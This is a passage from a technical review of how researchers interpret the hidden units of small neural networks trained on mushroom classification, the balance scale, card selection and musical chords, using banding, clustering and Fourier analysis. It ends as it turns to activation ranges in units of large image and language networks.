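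For the other 144 edible mushrooms, Dawson and Medler say the network combined units 0 and 2 with a logical "and". With μ fixed and units 1 and 3 silent, the signals from units 0 and 2 had to add up to within about 0.18 of zero for the output to reach 0.9. Unless both signals were negligible, one must have been positive and the other negative. This suggests that unit 0 cancelled the effect of unit 2, so that a band containing both edible and poisonous mushrooms could still lead to the right answer.

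### Teaching a network a decision tree

In *Mind, Body, World*, Dawson describes a larger study that he, Medler and three other colleagues published in 2000. They wanted to know whether a symbolic theory could be translated into a network. Their theory was a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer leads to either a classification or another question. A standard machine-learning program called ID3 produced a tree that classified every mushroom with at most five questions.

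| Question | Edible if | Inedible if | Ask the next question if |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the odour? | Almond, anise | Creosote, fishy, foul, musty, pungent, spicy | None |
| What colour is the spore print? | Black, brown, buff, chocolate, orange, yellow | Green, purple | White |
| What size are the gills? | Broad | | Narrow |
| What is the stalk surface above the ring? | Fibrous | Silky, scaly | Smooth |
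| Does it have bruises? | No | Yes | |

The tree has nine endpoints, five for edible mushrooms and four for inedible ones. The researchers rewrote each endpoint as a production, such as "if the mushroom has no odour, a white spore print and broad gills, then it is edible".

They then used extra output learning, in which a network has to output both an answer and a reason for it. Their network had 21 input units, five hidden value units and ten output value units. One output unit indicated whether the mushroom was edible, and each of the other nine represented an endpoint of the tree. For the mushroom in the example above, the network had to turn on the "edible" output and the output for the edible endpoint of the third question, and leave the other eight off. Training took 8,699 sweeps, about 80 times as many as the 1996 network needed.

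To interpret this network, the researchers grouped mushrooms by the activity they produced across the whole hidden layer. The network had five hidden units and nine reasons to represent, so each reason could not have its own unit. Some bands can also be interpreted only together with bands from other units, and grouping whole patterns of activity avoids having to interpret each unit first.

The researchers used *k*-means clustering and chose the smallest number of groups for which all the mushrooms in each group produced the same output response. Dawson justifies this by arguing that a correct mapping from hidden activity to responses must exist, because the trained network implements one.

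This rule gave 12 clusters. The researchers then looked for features that the mushrooms in each cluster shared, much as an analyst does with a band. For instance, the mushrooms in cluster 2 all smelled of almond or anise. Every cluster matched exactly one production. Six productions matched one cluster each, and the other three matched two each.

Dawson concluded that the network contained an exact translation of the decision tree, and that a classical model and a network can be equivalent at the algorithmic level. He took this as strong support for Vera and Simon's view that productions can describe any system that links situations to actions. He accepted, however, that one success does not show that every classical theory can be translated.

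### What the known answer can confirm

Nobody knew the logic network's method in advance, so nobody could check the analysis against a known answer. In the mushroom study, a network was trained with extra outputs to give the tree's reasons, so it was likely to use the tree. The analysis found a different algorithm in a network trained without those outputs. If it had found the tree in both networks, it might only have been describing regularities in the mushrooms. Dawson and Medler's 1996 network, which also had no extra outputs, used a default and a few exceptions instead of the tree's five questions.

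However, the match between clusters and productions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rule for choosing the number of clusters largely guarantees it. The ten outputs include one for each endpoint, so mushrooms from different endpoints have different correct responses and cannot share a cluster under the rule. Once the network had learned all ten outputs, every cluster had to match exactly one production, even if the network had memorised all 8,124 cases separately.

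The number of clusters, 12, suggests that mushrooms with the same reason produced similar hidden activity, since nine was the minimum and a disorderly hidden layer might have needed hundreds. The output units would account for some of this order, because each one had to fit all the mushrooms for its endpoint into a single slab of the space of hidden activity.

The same rule would also be more lenient for the comparison network. Because that network outputs only a verdict, its clusters can mix several endpoints that share the same verdict. A fairer test would require every cluster in both networks to contain a single endpoint, and then compare how many clusters each network needs. If the network without extra outputs needed far more than 12, the extra training would clearly have reorganised the hidden layer.

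Even then, the clusters would not show that the network tests features in the tree's order, because its hidden units add up all 21 inputs at once. The researchers had already removed that order when they rewrote the tree as productions, each of which lists all its conditions together. The match is therefore not strong equivalence, which requires the same steps.

A new mushroom could provide a stricter test. The tree classifies any mushroom that smells of almond as edible, whatever the colour of its spores. If no training example combined an almond odour with a green spore print, the researchers could present that combination and see whether the network still classified it as edible. If it did not, the network would be using information that the tree does not use.

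### Choosing cards

Peter Wason introduced his selection task in the 1960s. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, for example, A, B, 2 and 3. The participant has to choose the cards that could show whether this rule is true: "If there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other."

The correct choice is A and 3. The rule is false only if some card has an A and a number other than 2, and only these two cards could have that combination. The 2 cannot break the rule, whatever is on its back. Most people choose A and 2, or A alone.

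*On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* summarises 16 theories of the task. Some attribute the error to which inferences people find easy. Choosing A requires only modus ponens, but choosing 3 requires modus tollens, which people use less readily. Jonathan Evans proposed in 1977 that people sometimes reason and sometimes just pick the cards that the rule mentions. This matching strategy gives the correct answer if the rule is "If there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", because a card with both A and 2 would break that rule.

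Jacqueline Leighton and Dawson published a network model of the selection task in 2001 and examined what its hidden units encoded for different patterns of answers. The task is a hard case for an analysis that looks only at hidden units, because the same units could support different answers. Suppose that, for each card, one hidden unit detects whether the card shows a number and another detects whether its symbol appears in the rule. These detectors would be enough to produce any of the three common answers.

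| Card | Shows a number | Appears in the rule | Choose A only | Choose A and 2 | Choose A and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | On | On | On |
| B | No | No | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Off | On | Off |
| 3 | Yes | No | Off | Off | On |

To choose A and 2, an output unit only has to copy the second detector. To choose A alone, it has to turn on when the card appears in the rule and does not show a number. The correct answer is the exclusive OR of the two detectors, which a single value unit can compute.

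Three networks could therefore have identical bands in their hidden units and still give three different answers. Their weights to the output units would differ, so an analyst would have to examine those weights to explain why one network made the usual human error and another did not.

The way the cards are encoded also limits what such a model can reveal about people. Participants do much better with a rule such as "If a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19" than with the rule about letters and numbers, although the two problems have the same logical form. Most check the beer drinker and the person who is too young. If the input records only how each card relates to the rule, it is identical for both problems, so the network has to answer them in the same way.

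### Weight times distance

In the balance scale task, a child sees a beam with pegs at equal distances on either side of its centre. The experimenter puts some weights on one peg on each side while supports hold the beam still, and the child predicts what will happen when the supports are removed. The correct method is to multiply the number of weights on each side by their distance from the centre. The side with the larger product, called the torque, goes down. For example, if there are three weights on the left side's second peg and two on the right side's fourth, the right side goes down because 8 is greater than 6.

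In 1976 the psychologist Robert Siegler proposed that children pass through four rules for the balance scale. At first they compare only the weights, and later they also consider distance when the weights are equal. Next, they know that both always matter but have no consistent way to decide when one side has more weight and the other has more distance. Finally, some learn to multiply weight by distance. The theory predicts that children will get worse at some problems before they get better, because a child who looks only at weight is right whenever the heavier side goes down.

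Earlier models of the task had mostly tried to reproduce these stages. Dawson and Zimmerman (2003), in *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale*, instead trained a network to give the correct answers and then examined how it did so. Each side of the scale held one to five weights on one of five pegs, which gives 625 problems. For each side, five input units encoded the weight, with one unit turned on for every weight present, and five encoded the distance, with only the unit for the occupied peg turned on. The network had four hidden value units and two output value units, one for each side that could go down. Both outputs had to stay off if the scale balanced. The network solved every problem after 4,120 sweeps.

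None of the hidden units responded to weight alone or distance alone. Dawson and Zimmerman reasoned that the units could not be calculating torque, because a unit adds its inputs and has no way to multiply them. They suggested that each unit used an additive rule: add weight and distance on each side and compare the totals. The net inputs of the four units had correlations of 0.97, 0.97, −0.92 and −0.97 with this rule, and of 0.92, 0.92, −0.87 and −0.92 with the difference in torque. (The printed formulas subtract the sides in opposite directions, so the signs for one of the two rules must be reversed.)

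Dawson and Zimmerman write that the additive rule solves every problem in the training set, but it gets 52 of the 625 wrong.

| Left side | Right side | Torques | Sums | Correct answer | Additive rule | Errors of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 weight, peg 5 | 3 weights, peg 3 | 5 and 9 | 6 and 6 | Right goes down | Balance | 40 |
| 1 weight, peg 5 | 2 weights, peg 3 | 5 and 6 | 6 and 5 | Right goes down | Left goes down | 8 |
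| 1 weight, peg 4 | 2 weights, peg 2 | 4 and 4 | 5 and 4 | Balance | Left goes down | 4 |

The network made none of these errors, so the additive rule cannot be a complete account of its method.

Nor does the rule's higher correlation count in its favour. The torque on one side can be written as

weight × distance = 3(weight + distance) − 9 + (weight − 3)(distance − 3)

The last term depends on how weight and distance combine. Over the full set of problems, it is uncorrelated with any sum of separate contributions from the inputs, and a hidden unit's net input is always such a sum. The correlation of any unit's net input with the torque difference is therefore exactly 0.949 times its correlation with the additive rule. The additive rule would have appeared to fit better even before the network was trained.

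A sum can also replace multiplication if it adds logarithms, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The input code allows this because each peg has its own input unit, so a hidden unit can assign any value to each of the five distances. The weight code is just as flexible. A hidden unit could therefore add the logarithms of weight and distance for the left side, subtract those for the right, and compare the torques exactly.

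Such a unit would have a correlation of 0.97 with the additive rule and 0.92 with the torque difference, which are the published figures for three of the four hidden units. This does not prove that the network used logarithms, because other combinations of connection weights could produce the same correlations, but the published evidence fits logarithms as well as it fits the additive rule. The trained connection weights could help to decide between them, because going from one weight to two on the scale should change the net input about three times as much as going from four to five if the network used logarithms, and by the same amount if it used the additive rule.

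### Seven kinds of balance problem

Each hidden unit was active over only part of the range of net inputs. Only unit 1 responded when the left side had a large advantage, and only unit 3 responded when the right side did. When the sides were more evenly matched, several units responded at once. Dawson and Zimmerman called this coarse coding and then clustered the activity of the whole hidden layer, as in the mushroom study.

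They report no bands, and clear ones would be unlikely given the correlations. The additive rule has 17 possible results, from −8 to 8, so a unit that followed it perfectly would have a few separate levels of activity. At a correlation of 0.97, the net inputs for each result would typically vary by about 0.7 of the distance to the next result, enough for neighbouring levels to overlap. If the units compared logarithms, there would be dozens of possible values even without this variation.

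The same rule for choosing the number of clusters gave seven. Three contained problems in which the left side goes down, three contained problems in which the right side goes down, and one contained problems that balance. Dawson and Zimmerman proposed these clusters as an alternative to Siegler's six types of problem. In a graph of left torque against right torque, each cluster occupied its own region, whereas most of Siegler's types overlapped. Within those types, the correlation between the two torques was about 0.3, compared with 0.64 to 0.99 within the network's unbalanced clusters.

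Much of that contrast arises because each of Siegler's types includes problems that tip either way, while each of the network's clusters contains only problems that tip the same way. Among problems with equal distances and unequal weights, the correlation is 0.31. Splitting these problems by which side is heavier raises it to 0.75 in each half, which is within the range for the network's clusters.

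Dawson and Zimmerman thought the clusters reflected differences in torque, and predicted that people would take longer to judge problems with smaller differences. Zimmerman's 1999 experiments with adults supported the prediction, and pilot work with eight-year-olds showed the same trend. Siegler's types did not predict the children's response times.

Most of the clusters were narrow triangles on the graph of the two torques. Problems with similar torque differences would form parallel strips, while problems with similar ratios would form triangles that meet at the origin. The triangles therefore fit a comparison of logarithms, which depends on the ratio, although regions based on the additive rule would also widen as the torques increased. An experiment could test whether people use the difference or the ratio. Torques of 1 and 2 have a smaller difference but a larger ratio than torques of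 20 and 25, so people should answer the first problem more slowly if they use the difference and more quickly if they use the ratio.

### Inputs that are not logical bits

Definite features translate easily into statements about logical arguments, but not into statements about balance. If a hidden unit had a band containing all 49 balanced problems and no others, the band would have a simple meaning, equal torque on both sides, but a search for definite features would find nothing useful in it. No informative bit would be constant across the band, and no informative pair of bits would always be equal or always opposite, because one weight on the fourth peg balances two on the second as well as four on the first.

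The 2000 mushroom network had as many input units as features, which suggests that each unit represented a whole feature as a number. Odour, for example, has nine possible values. A constant feature is still easy to find, but whether a search finds a relation between two features may depend on how the researcher numbered their values. Suppose that odours 1, 2 and 3 always occur with ring types 1, 3 and 2 respectively. Each feature completely determines the other, but their correlation is only 0.5, so a search for perfect correlations would miss the connection. Giving every value its own input unit would avoid this problem.

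For quantities, an analyst can compare a unit's net input with a formula, as Dawson and Zimmerman did. But the analyst has to think of the formula first, whereas a search for definite features checks every bit and pair of bits without needing a hypothesis. A formula can also be misleading even when it fits closely. In the balance scale network, a formula can have a correlation of 0.97 with a hidden unit and still give the wrong answer to problems that the network solves.

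## Networks that name musical chords

Analysts could describe many of the logic network's bands from the inputs alone, while Dawson and Zimmerman reported no bands in the balance scale network. The Alberta group's chord networks lie between these cases. They have clear bands, but most of the bands contain several types of chord, and Dawson relied on the hidden units' weights to explain them.

In *Artificial Neural Networks that Classify Musical Chords*, Yaremchuk and Dawson (2008) described hidden units that arranged chords in a simple geometric space, which the output units divided into regions. In *Connectionist Representations of Tonal Music*, Dawson (2018) traces the group's interest in music to this work and to a 2005 paper with Yaremchuk. The networks contained formal rules, as he had hoped, but these often differed from the rules of Western music theory. One of the book's most complicated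 networks identifies 12 types of four-note chord.

### Twelve notes and twelve chord types

Neighbouring keys on a piano are one semitone apart, and note names repeat every 12 semitones. The network does not distinguish a high C from a low C, so it needs only 12 input bits, one for each note name.

A chord's type depends on the distances between its notes. A major seventh chord, for example, has a starting note, called the root, and the notes 4, 7 and 11 semitones above it. With C as the root, the notes are C, E, G and B. Each of the 12 types can start on any of the 12 notes, which gives 144 training patterns.

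The last column below shows how many notes of the chord on C belong to each of two sets. The first set is C, D, E, F♯, G♯ and A♯, and the second is C♯, D♯, F, G, A and B. Moving a chord up one semitone swaps the two numbers.

| Chord type | Symbol | Notes with C as root | Notes from each set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented seventh | aug7 | C, E, G♯, A♯ | 4 and 0 |
| Seventh, flat five | 7♭5 | C, E, F♯, A♯ | 4 and 0 |
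| Dominant seventh | 7 | C, E, G, A♯ | 3 and 1 |
| Added ninth | add9 | C, D, E, G | 3 and 1 |
| Minor sixth | m6 | C, D♯, G, A | 1 and 3 |
| Minor, major seventh | m(maj7) | C, D♯, G, B | 1 and 3 |
| Major seventh | maj7 | C, E, G, B | 2 and 2 |
| Sixth | 6 | C, E, G, A | 2 and 2 |
| Minor seventh | m7 | C, D♯, G, A♯ | 2 and 2 |
| Diminished seventh | dim7 | C, D♯, F♯, A | 2 and 2 |
| Minor added ninth | m(add9) | C, D, D♯, G | 2 and 2 |
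| Seventh, suspended fourth | 7sus4 | C, F, G, A♯ | 2 and 2 |

(The book prints the same formula for the augmented seventh and the seventh with a flat five. The augmented seventh should have a raised fifth, as it does here.)

Some chords have two names. A sixth chord on C has the same notes as a minor seventh on A, and the network has to turn on both output units for it. Some chords also repeat the same notes when moved up the keyboard. The diminished seventh does this every three semitones, so its 12 versions contain only three different sets of notes. The 144 patterns contain 117 different sets of notes.

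Dawson mistakenly writes that dominant sevenths and minor sixths also share their notes. From the root up to its octave, the gaps between notes are 4, 3, 3 and 2 semitones in a dominant seventh, and 3, 4, 2 and 3 in a minor sixth. The two chords are mirror images, and the classification system that Dawson cites gives mirror images the same number, which may explain the mistake. His results also contradict his claim, because chords with identical notes would always fall in the same band, and one band contains minor sixths but no dominant sevenths.

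The network had 12 inputs, seven hidden value units and 12 output value units, one for each chord type. Networks of this size typically met the usual standard of accuracy after 7,000 to 10,000 sweeps, and the one Dawson analysed took 7,236.

### Three bands from two sets of notes

Hidden unit 1, whose μ is −0.01, has positive weights from every note in one of the two sets above and negative weights from every note in the other. Dawson calls such a set a "strange circle" when all its members have nearly the same weight. It is a circle because repeated steps of two semitones lead back to the starting note, and it is strange because different notes have almost the same effect on the unit.

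The unit's density plot has three bands. Band A holds 24 chords with an activity of zero, band B holds 48 with activities from 0.11 to 0.20, and band C holds 72 with activities from 0.99 to 1.

The balance between positive and negative weights explains all three. A chord with two notes from each set produces two positive and two negative signals, which cancel. A chord with three notes from one set and one from the other leaves two signals uncancelled, and a chord with all its notes from one set leaves four. The activities in band B correspond to net inputs about 0.7 to 0.8 away from μ, so the typical weight must have a size of about 0.39. The table uses this estimate and treats μ as zero.

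| Notes from each set | Net input, ignoring sign | Activity | Chord types | Chords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1.56 | 0.00 | aug7, 7♭5 | 24 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 7, add9, m6, m(maj7) | 48 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 1.00 | maj7, 6, m7, dim7, m(add9), 7sus4 | 72 |

Dawson's explanation of band B is more complicated. In this unit, notes six semitones apart (a tritone) have identical weights, and the weights differ slightly between tritone pairs, so he examines which pairs each chord's notes come from. The pairs help to explain the small differences within a band, but counting the notes from each set is enough to separate the three bands.

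A search for definite features would find none in any of these bands. Each band contains every version of its chord types, so every note is present in some of its chords and absent from others, and no bit is constant. Two bits could always be opposite only if every chord in the band contained exactly six notes. They could always be equal only if every chord in the band kept the same notes when moved up by the distance between the two notes. None of the three bands meets either condition.

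Each band has a simple description, such as "two notes from each set", but an analyst would be unlikely to think of those two sets without first seeing the weights.

### Two units that share the work

Hidden unit 2 divides the notes into three sets of four, with the notes in each set spaced three semitones apart. The weights are 0.79 for one set, −0.07 for another and −0.50 for the third, and μ is −0.13. A major seventh chord always has two notes from one set and one from each of the others, so the unit's activity depends on which set the two notes come from.

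| Weight of the set that supplies two notes | Net input | Activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| −0.50 | −0.28 | 0.93 |

Moving the chord up one semitone moves every note into the next set, so each row contains four of the 12 major sevenths. Eight of the 12 turn the unit on, and the other four leave it off. The same is true of five other chord types. The unit's highest band therefore holds eight chords of each of these six types and four diminished sevenths, 52 chords in all.

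Hidden unit 4 turns on for exactly the 24 chords of those six types that unit 2 misses. Its weights are arranged similarly, but a different set of notes has the large positive weight. Dawson points out that these chords belong with the others musically. Someone who read only unit 2's bands would find what looks like an arbitrary two thirds of six chord types. The weights show that unit 2 misses the other third because of where its sets of notes happen to fall.

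### Four pure bands out of 31

Dawson calls a band pure if it contains only one type of chord, and he counts only four pure bands among the network's 31. One of the four contains both dominant sevenths and minor sixths, which he counts as one type because he believes they have the same notes. They have different notes, so only three bands are pure.

The three pure bands are also small. One contains two minor chords with a major seventh, another contains two minor sixths, and the third contains eight patterns, which are four sixth chords each listed under both of its names. The roots of the two minor sixths, C♯ and G, are a tritone apart. Their band is from unit 6, which gives notes a tritone apart the same weight, so any chord produces the same activity in it as the copy six semitones higher. The band is pure only because no other type of chord produced a similar activity.

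Purity is therefore a poor measure of how readable a band is. All three bands of unit 1 are impure, though a single count of notes determines their contents. A pure band matches one of the names the analyst gave to the output units, but a hidden unit can respond to a simple property of chords that has no such name.

To explain how the network names a chord from impure bands, Dawson looks for the type that appears in every band of the chord's band pattern. This is the coarse coding that Piercey and Dawson found in the family-relations network. He gives the seven activities for one unidentified chord:

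| Hidden unit | Activity | Band | Chord types in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | B | 7, m6, m(maj7), add9 |
| 2 | 0.02 | A | All 12 |
| 3 | 0.01 | A | 6, m7, maj7, 7sus4, add9, m(add9) |
| 4 | 0.99 | C | maj7, aug7, m(maj7), 7sus4, add9, m(add9) |
| 5 | 0.32 | C | aug7, 7sus4, add9, m(add9) |
| 6 | 0.05 | A | All except 6, m7 and dim7 |
| 7 | 0.00 | A | All except dim7, 7♭5 and 7sus4 |

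Only the added ninth appears in every row. The book gives two different lists for band C of unit 5. Its worked example has 7, m6, m(maj7) and add9, while its full list of bands has the four types shown here. Both lead to the same answer, because the added ninth is the only type that the bands of units 1 and 3 share.

Dawson's second example is less secure. He identifies the chord as a dominant seventh, but according to the full list of bands, the minor sixth also appears in all seven. His working shows only three chord types in unit 6's band, while the full list has four. His answer is right only if the minor sixth doesn't belong in that band.

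Intersecting types is also imprecise, because a type counts as present even if only a few of its chords are in the band. Two types could therefore remain possible even if one of them has no chord with the whole band pattern. Comparing the individual chords in each band would avoid this.

Each output unit responds to a thin slab of the space formed by the seven hidden activities. Dawson argues that slicing this space has the same effect as intersecting bands, because chords in the same band have nearly the same activity. He does not claim that the output units compare lists of chord types. Chords within each of unit 1's bands do have nearly the same activity, but unit 4's lower band, in his description, runs from 0.00 to 0.50. An output unit with a weight of 1 from unit 4 could respond very differently to two chords at opposite ends of that band. An analyst can use the band letter alone to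 narrow down the chord type, but the output units use the exact activity.

### From strange circles to cosines

A strange circle is a pattern of weights that repeats at regular intervals around the 12 notes. Fourier analysis, the standard mathematical tool for repeating patterns, breaks a pattern down into cosine waves. Music theorists already used it on chords. Yust (2017), in *Review of Emmanuel Amiot, Music through Fourier Space*, describes two decades of work on the discrete Fourier transform, the version for a fixed number of points.

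In *Artificial Neural Networks Solve Musical Problems With Fourier Phase Spaces*, Dawson, Perez and Sylvestre (2020) compared hidden units' weights with six cosine waves. The waves had frequencies from 1 to 6, where frequency is the number of cycles a wave completes over the 12 notes. For each hidden unit, they shifted each wave until its correlation with the unit's 12 weights was as high as possible.

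They trained 20 value-unit networks on each of three tasks, using the smallest hidden layer that could solve each one.

| Task | Patterns | Hidden units per network | Mean correlation with the best-fitting wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the distance between two notes | 66 | 4 | 0.945 |
| Name the mode of a seven-note scale | 84 | 5 | 0.881 |
| Name the type of a three-note chord | 48 | 3 | 0.92 |

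Across all 240 hidden units, the weights had a mean correlation of 0.91 with the best-fitting wave and 0.28 with the next best. Even twelve random weights would have correlations of about 0.65 and 0.5, because the procedure tries six frequencies and shifts each wave to fit. The networks' weights are much closer to a single wave, although the other frequencies still account for about a sixth of the variation.

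Most of the strange circles in the 2018 chord network can also be described as cosine waves. A wave of frequency 6 repeats every two semitones, which produces the two sets of notes in unit 1. A wave of frequency 4 repeats every three semitones, as the weights of unit 2 do. Any three numbers repeated around the 12 notes equal a wave of frequency 4 plus a constant, so the circle and wave descriptions of this unit are equivalent. Unit 7's weights repeat every four semitones and reverse their sign every two, so they form a wave of frequency 3.

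### What the waves say about a band

A music theorist can use a clock face called a phase space to find how strongly a chord contains a given frequency. For frequency 1, the 12 notes go round the clock in order, 30 degrees apart. For frequency 3, each semitone is a step of 90 degrees, so C, E and G♯ all land at the top. The theorist draws an arrow from the centre to each note of the chord and adds the arrows together. The length of the summed arrow is the chord's magnitude at that frequency, and its direction is the chord's phase. Moving the chord up or down the keyboard turns the arrow without changing its length.

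If a hidden unit's weights form a cosine wave of height *A* and average zero, its net input for a chord is

net input = *A* × (chord's magnitude) × cos(angle between the chord's phase and the unit's phase)

In the 2018 network, this formula can explain the bands of unit 7, whose μ is close to zero (−0.02). The 12 chord types have the following magnitudes at frequency 3.

| Chord types | Magnitude at frequency 3 |
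|---|---|
| 7♭5, 7sus4, dim7 | 0 |
| 7, m6, add9 | 1.41 |
| 6, m7, aug7, m(add9) | 2 |
| maj7 | 2.83 |
| m(maj7) | 3.16 |

The unit's highest band contains all 36 chords with no frequency-3 component and no others, even though it counts as impure and its three chord types seem to have little in common musically. The middle band contains 24 chords, half of those whose frequency-3 component has a magnitude of 2. Their phases are close enough to a right angle from the unit's phase that the net input is fairly small, which produces activities of 0.09 to 0.19. Unit 1's highest band works the same way as this unit's highest band, since a chord with two notes from each set has no frequency-6 component.

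A value unit with μ near zero is fully on when a chord lacks the unit's frequency or is at a right angle to its phase, and it is off when the match is strong. Dawson and colleagues instead write that hidden-unit activity represents the similarity between a chord and the unit's phase space. All seven hidden units in the 2018 network had μ between −0.13 and 0.07, so reading high activity as similarity would misinterpret the units' highest bands.

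### Why the weights might form waves

Dawson and colleagues found the waves surprising because nothing in the learning rule resembles a Fourier transform. The design of the training sets partly explains the waves.

In the chord tasks, each chord type occurs at all 12 positions with the same correct answer, so all 12 notes are equivalent. At the start of training, the weights are small and μ is 0, so a hidden unit's activity is approximately 1 − π(net)². The output units respond almost identically to every chord, so the errors depend only on the chord's type. The learning rule then multiplies the hidden unit's 12 weights by a matrix in which each entry depends only on the distance between two notes.

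Grids of this kind, called circulant matrices, enlarge or shrink each cosine wave without mixing the frequencies. One frequency will usually grow faster than the others and dominate the weights. The growth rates also depend on the hidden unit's connections to the output units. These connections start at random values, so different hidden units can develop different dominant frequencies.

This calculation applies only to the beginning of training, and a single wave may not still dominate at the end. It suggests leaving some roots out of the training set as a test, so that the notes no longer have equal status. If the waves became much less regular, the balanced training set would be a large part of the explanation. Dawson and colleagues asked whether the result depends on how the network receives the notes, and whether sigmoid units would also produce it.

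### Sigmoid units and three-note chords

Sigmoid units develop similar waves. Perez, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Artificial Neural Networks Classify Musical Triads*, trained networks on chords and interpreted them to show how modellers can avoid Bonini's paradox. In an earlier version of the study, reported in *Connectionism, Music and Fourier Phase Spaces*, Pérez (2022) trained 20 networks of sigmoid units to classify three-note chords, or triads, as major, minor, diminished or augmented. Each network had eight hidden units and learned all 48 triads in 4,888 to 39,509 sweeps.

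The mean correlation was 0.83 for the best-fitting frequency and 0.35 for the next best, and the lowest correlation for a best-fitting frequency was 0.49. The waves therefore do not depend on the Gaussian curve, although they are less pure than in the value-unit networks.

Value-unit networks had needed only three hidden units for this task. However, Pérez fixed θ at 0 in every sigmoid unit, while the value units could adjust μ. This restriction may be the only reason some of the five extra hidden units were needed.

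Pérez published the weights of one network, which are enough to work out what its density plots would look like. Hidden unit 1's weights repeat every three semitones (about −9.1, −1.2 and 13.8), so they too form a wave of frequency 4. The net inputs below are averages for each group of triads.

| Triads | Roots | Number | Net input | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diminished | C, D♯, F♯, A | 4 | −27.3 | 0.00 |
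| Minor | C, D♯, F♯, A | 4 | −19.4 | 0.00 |
| Major | C, D♯, F♯, A | 4 | −11.4 | 0.00 |
| Major | D, F, G♯, B | 4 | −4.4 | 0.01 |
| Diminished | C♯, E, G, A♯ | 4 | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Augmented | All | 12 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Minor | C♯, E, G, A♯ | 4 | 11.5 | 1.00 |
| Minor | D, F, G♯, B | 4 | 18.5 | 1.00 |
| Major | C♯, E, G, A♯ | 4 | 26.5 | 1.00 |
| Diminished | D, F, G♯, B | 4 | 41.5 | 1.00 |

A plot of net input would have ten separate, pure groups. A plot of activity would have two mixed clusters, one of 20 triads near 0 and one of 28 near 1. By Dawson's measure of purity, the unit would be completely readable before the activation function and unreadable after it. The network needs other hidden units to recover most of the distinctions this one loses.

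Pérez explains the network's answers much as Dawson did, by intersecting the groups of triads that produce a given activity in each hidden unit. In his example, the intersection contains only minor triads. The method is effectively band reading applied to sigmoid units, though Pérez does not call it that.

### A network process or an analyst's tool

Pérez compares a hidden unit to an object that vibrates in response to a sound close to its own frequency. The logistic curve always rises, so a sigmoid unit is more active when a chord's phase is closer to its own. When one network was given the F major triad, the net inputs of its eight hidden units correlated at 0.98 with the cosines of the angles between the units' phases and the chord's. Pérez then measured the similarity between every triad and every hidden unit at all six frequencies together. Across 7,680 comparisons, this similarity correlated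 at 0.69 with the unit's activity.

Pérez finds that figure remarkable because the network only multiplies and adds, while his measure of similarity comes from a Fourier transform. But Parseval's theorem, a standard identity, guarantees a close connection between the two. Multiplying 12 weights by 12 inputs and adding the results always gives a sum of products of their Fourier components. This holds for any weights, whether they are random or come from a network trained on an unrelated task. The correlation can still fall below 1 because Pérez's measure ignores the overall size of the weights and their average, and because the logistic curve flattens large net inputs.

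Each unit's weights are concentrated at one frequency, which the theorem does not require, so this is better evidence that the network works with Fourier components. The fact that its net inputs can be written in Fourier terms is not evidence, because this is true of any net input.

Perez and Dawson addressed this question in "The Discrete Fourier Transform: A Network Process, Or A Tool For Network Interpretation?" Dawson's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists the paper as under review at *PLOS One*, with a revision submitted in June 2025.

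A researcher could partly answer this question by replacing each hidden unit's weights with their best-fitting wave, which would remove the other frequencies, and checking whether the network still named the chords correctly. If it did, a single frequency per unit would be enough to explain its answers. If it didn't, the remaining variation in the weights would matter, and labelling a band with one frequency would be incomplete. For the test to be fair, the researcher would need to be free to readjust μ or θ, because the replacement also removes the average of the weights, which shifts every net input.

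In a more recent study, *Simple Artificial Neural Networks can use Cantometrics to Assign Folk Songs*, the group trained networks without hidden units to assign 1,603 folk songs to six cultural regions (Dawson, Frishkopf and colleagues, 2026). They described each song with features the folklorist Alan Lomax devised, such as the shape of its melody, and connected 222 input units directly to the output units. They argue that starting from meaningful features makes a hidden layer unnecessary, so researchers can interpret the network from its output weights. Such a network has no hidden-unit bands to interpret, and explanations of it can use only the features that people chose beforehand.

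## Activation ranges in the units of large networks

Unlike the folk-song network, networks that process raw text or images need many hidden units. Some researchers have recently asked whether different activity levels of one such unit have different meanings, which is the idea behind banding. The closest work is *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) and *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025). Neither paper cites the 1995 study by Berkeley and his colleagues, so the similar idea arose independently.

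This literature uses "banding" and "activation density" in different senses from this report. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021) uses "weight banding" for a pattern of horizontal stripes in the weights of an image network's final convolutional layer. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) uses "activation density" for the share of inputs on which a feature fires.

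### Why the 1995 procedure does not transfer

Berkeley's search for definite features works for the logic problems because each argument is only 14 bits long and every bit belongs to a simple code. A language model converts each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. No single number means anything as simple as "this letter is negated", so an analyst has to label the inputs beforehand, or read them and look for a common theme.

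The training set is also too large to plot in full. Dawson and Medler's mushroom plots had 8,124 dots each, while a large language model's training text can run to trillions of tokens. Analysts have to use a sample, or look only at the inputs that excite a unit most. The text is also so varied that its activations are likely to fill the gaps that would otherwise separate bands.

Many units in large networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has units by giving each property its own combination of units. Each unit then takes part in many combinations.

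Some of the mixed bands in the chord networks reflected a simple property, such as the number of notes. Nobody has found a comparable property shared by web requests and Korean text, which can activate the same polysemantic unit. An analyst could still use bands to interpret such a unit if each unrelated property produced its own level of activity.

### Five ranges in an image network

Researchers who labelled the units of image networks had usually looked only at the highest 0.5 percent of a unit's activities, but La Rosa and colleagues examined the whole range. Their main network was ResNet18, an image classifier, and they used pictures whose contents people had marked and labelled. A unit in such a network has a separate activity for each part of a picture, so they could compare where a unit was active with where a label applied.

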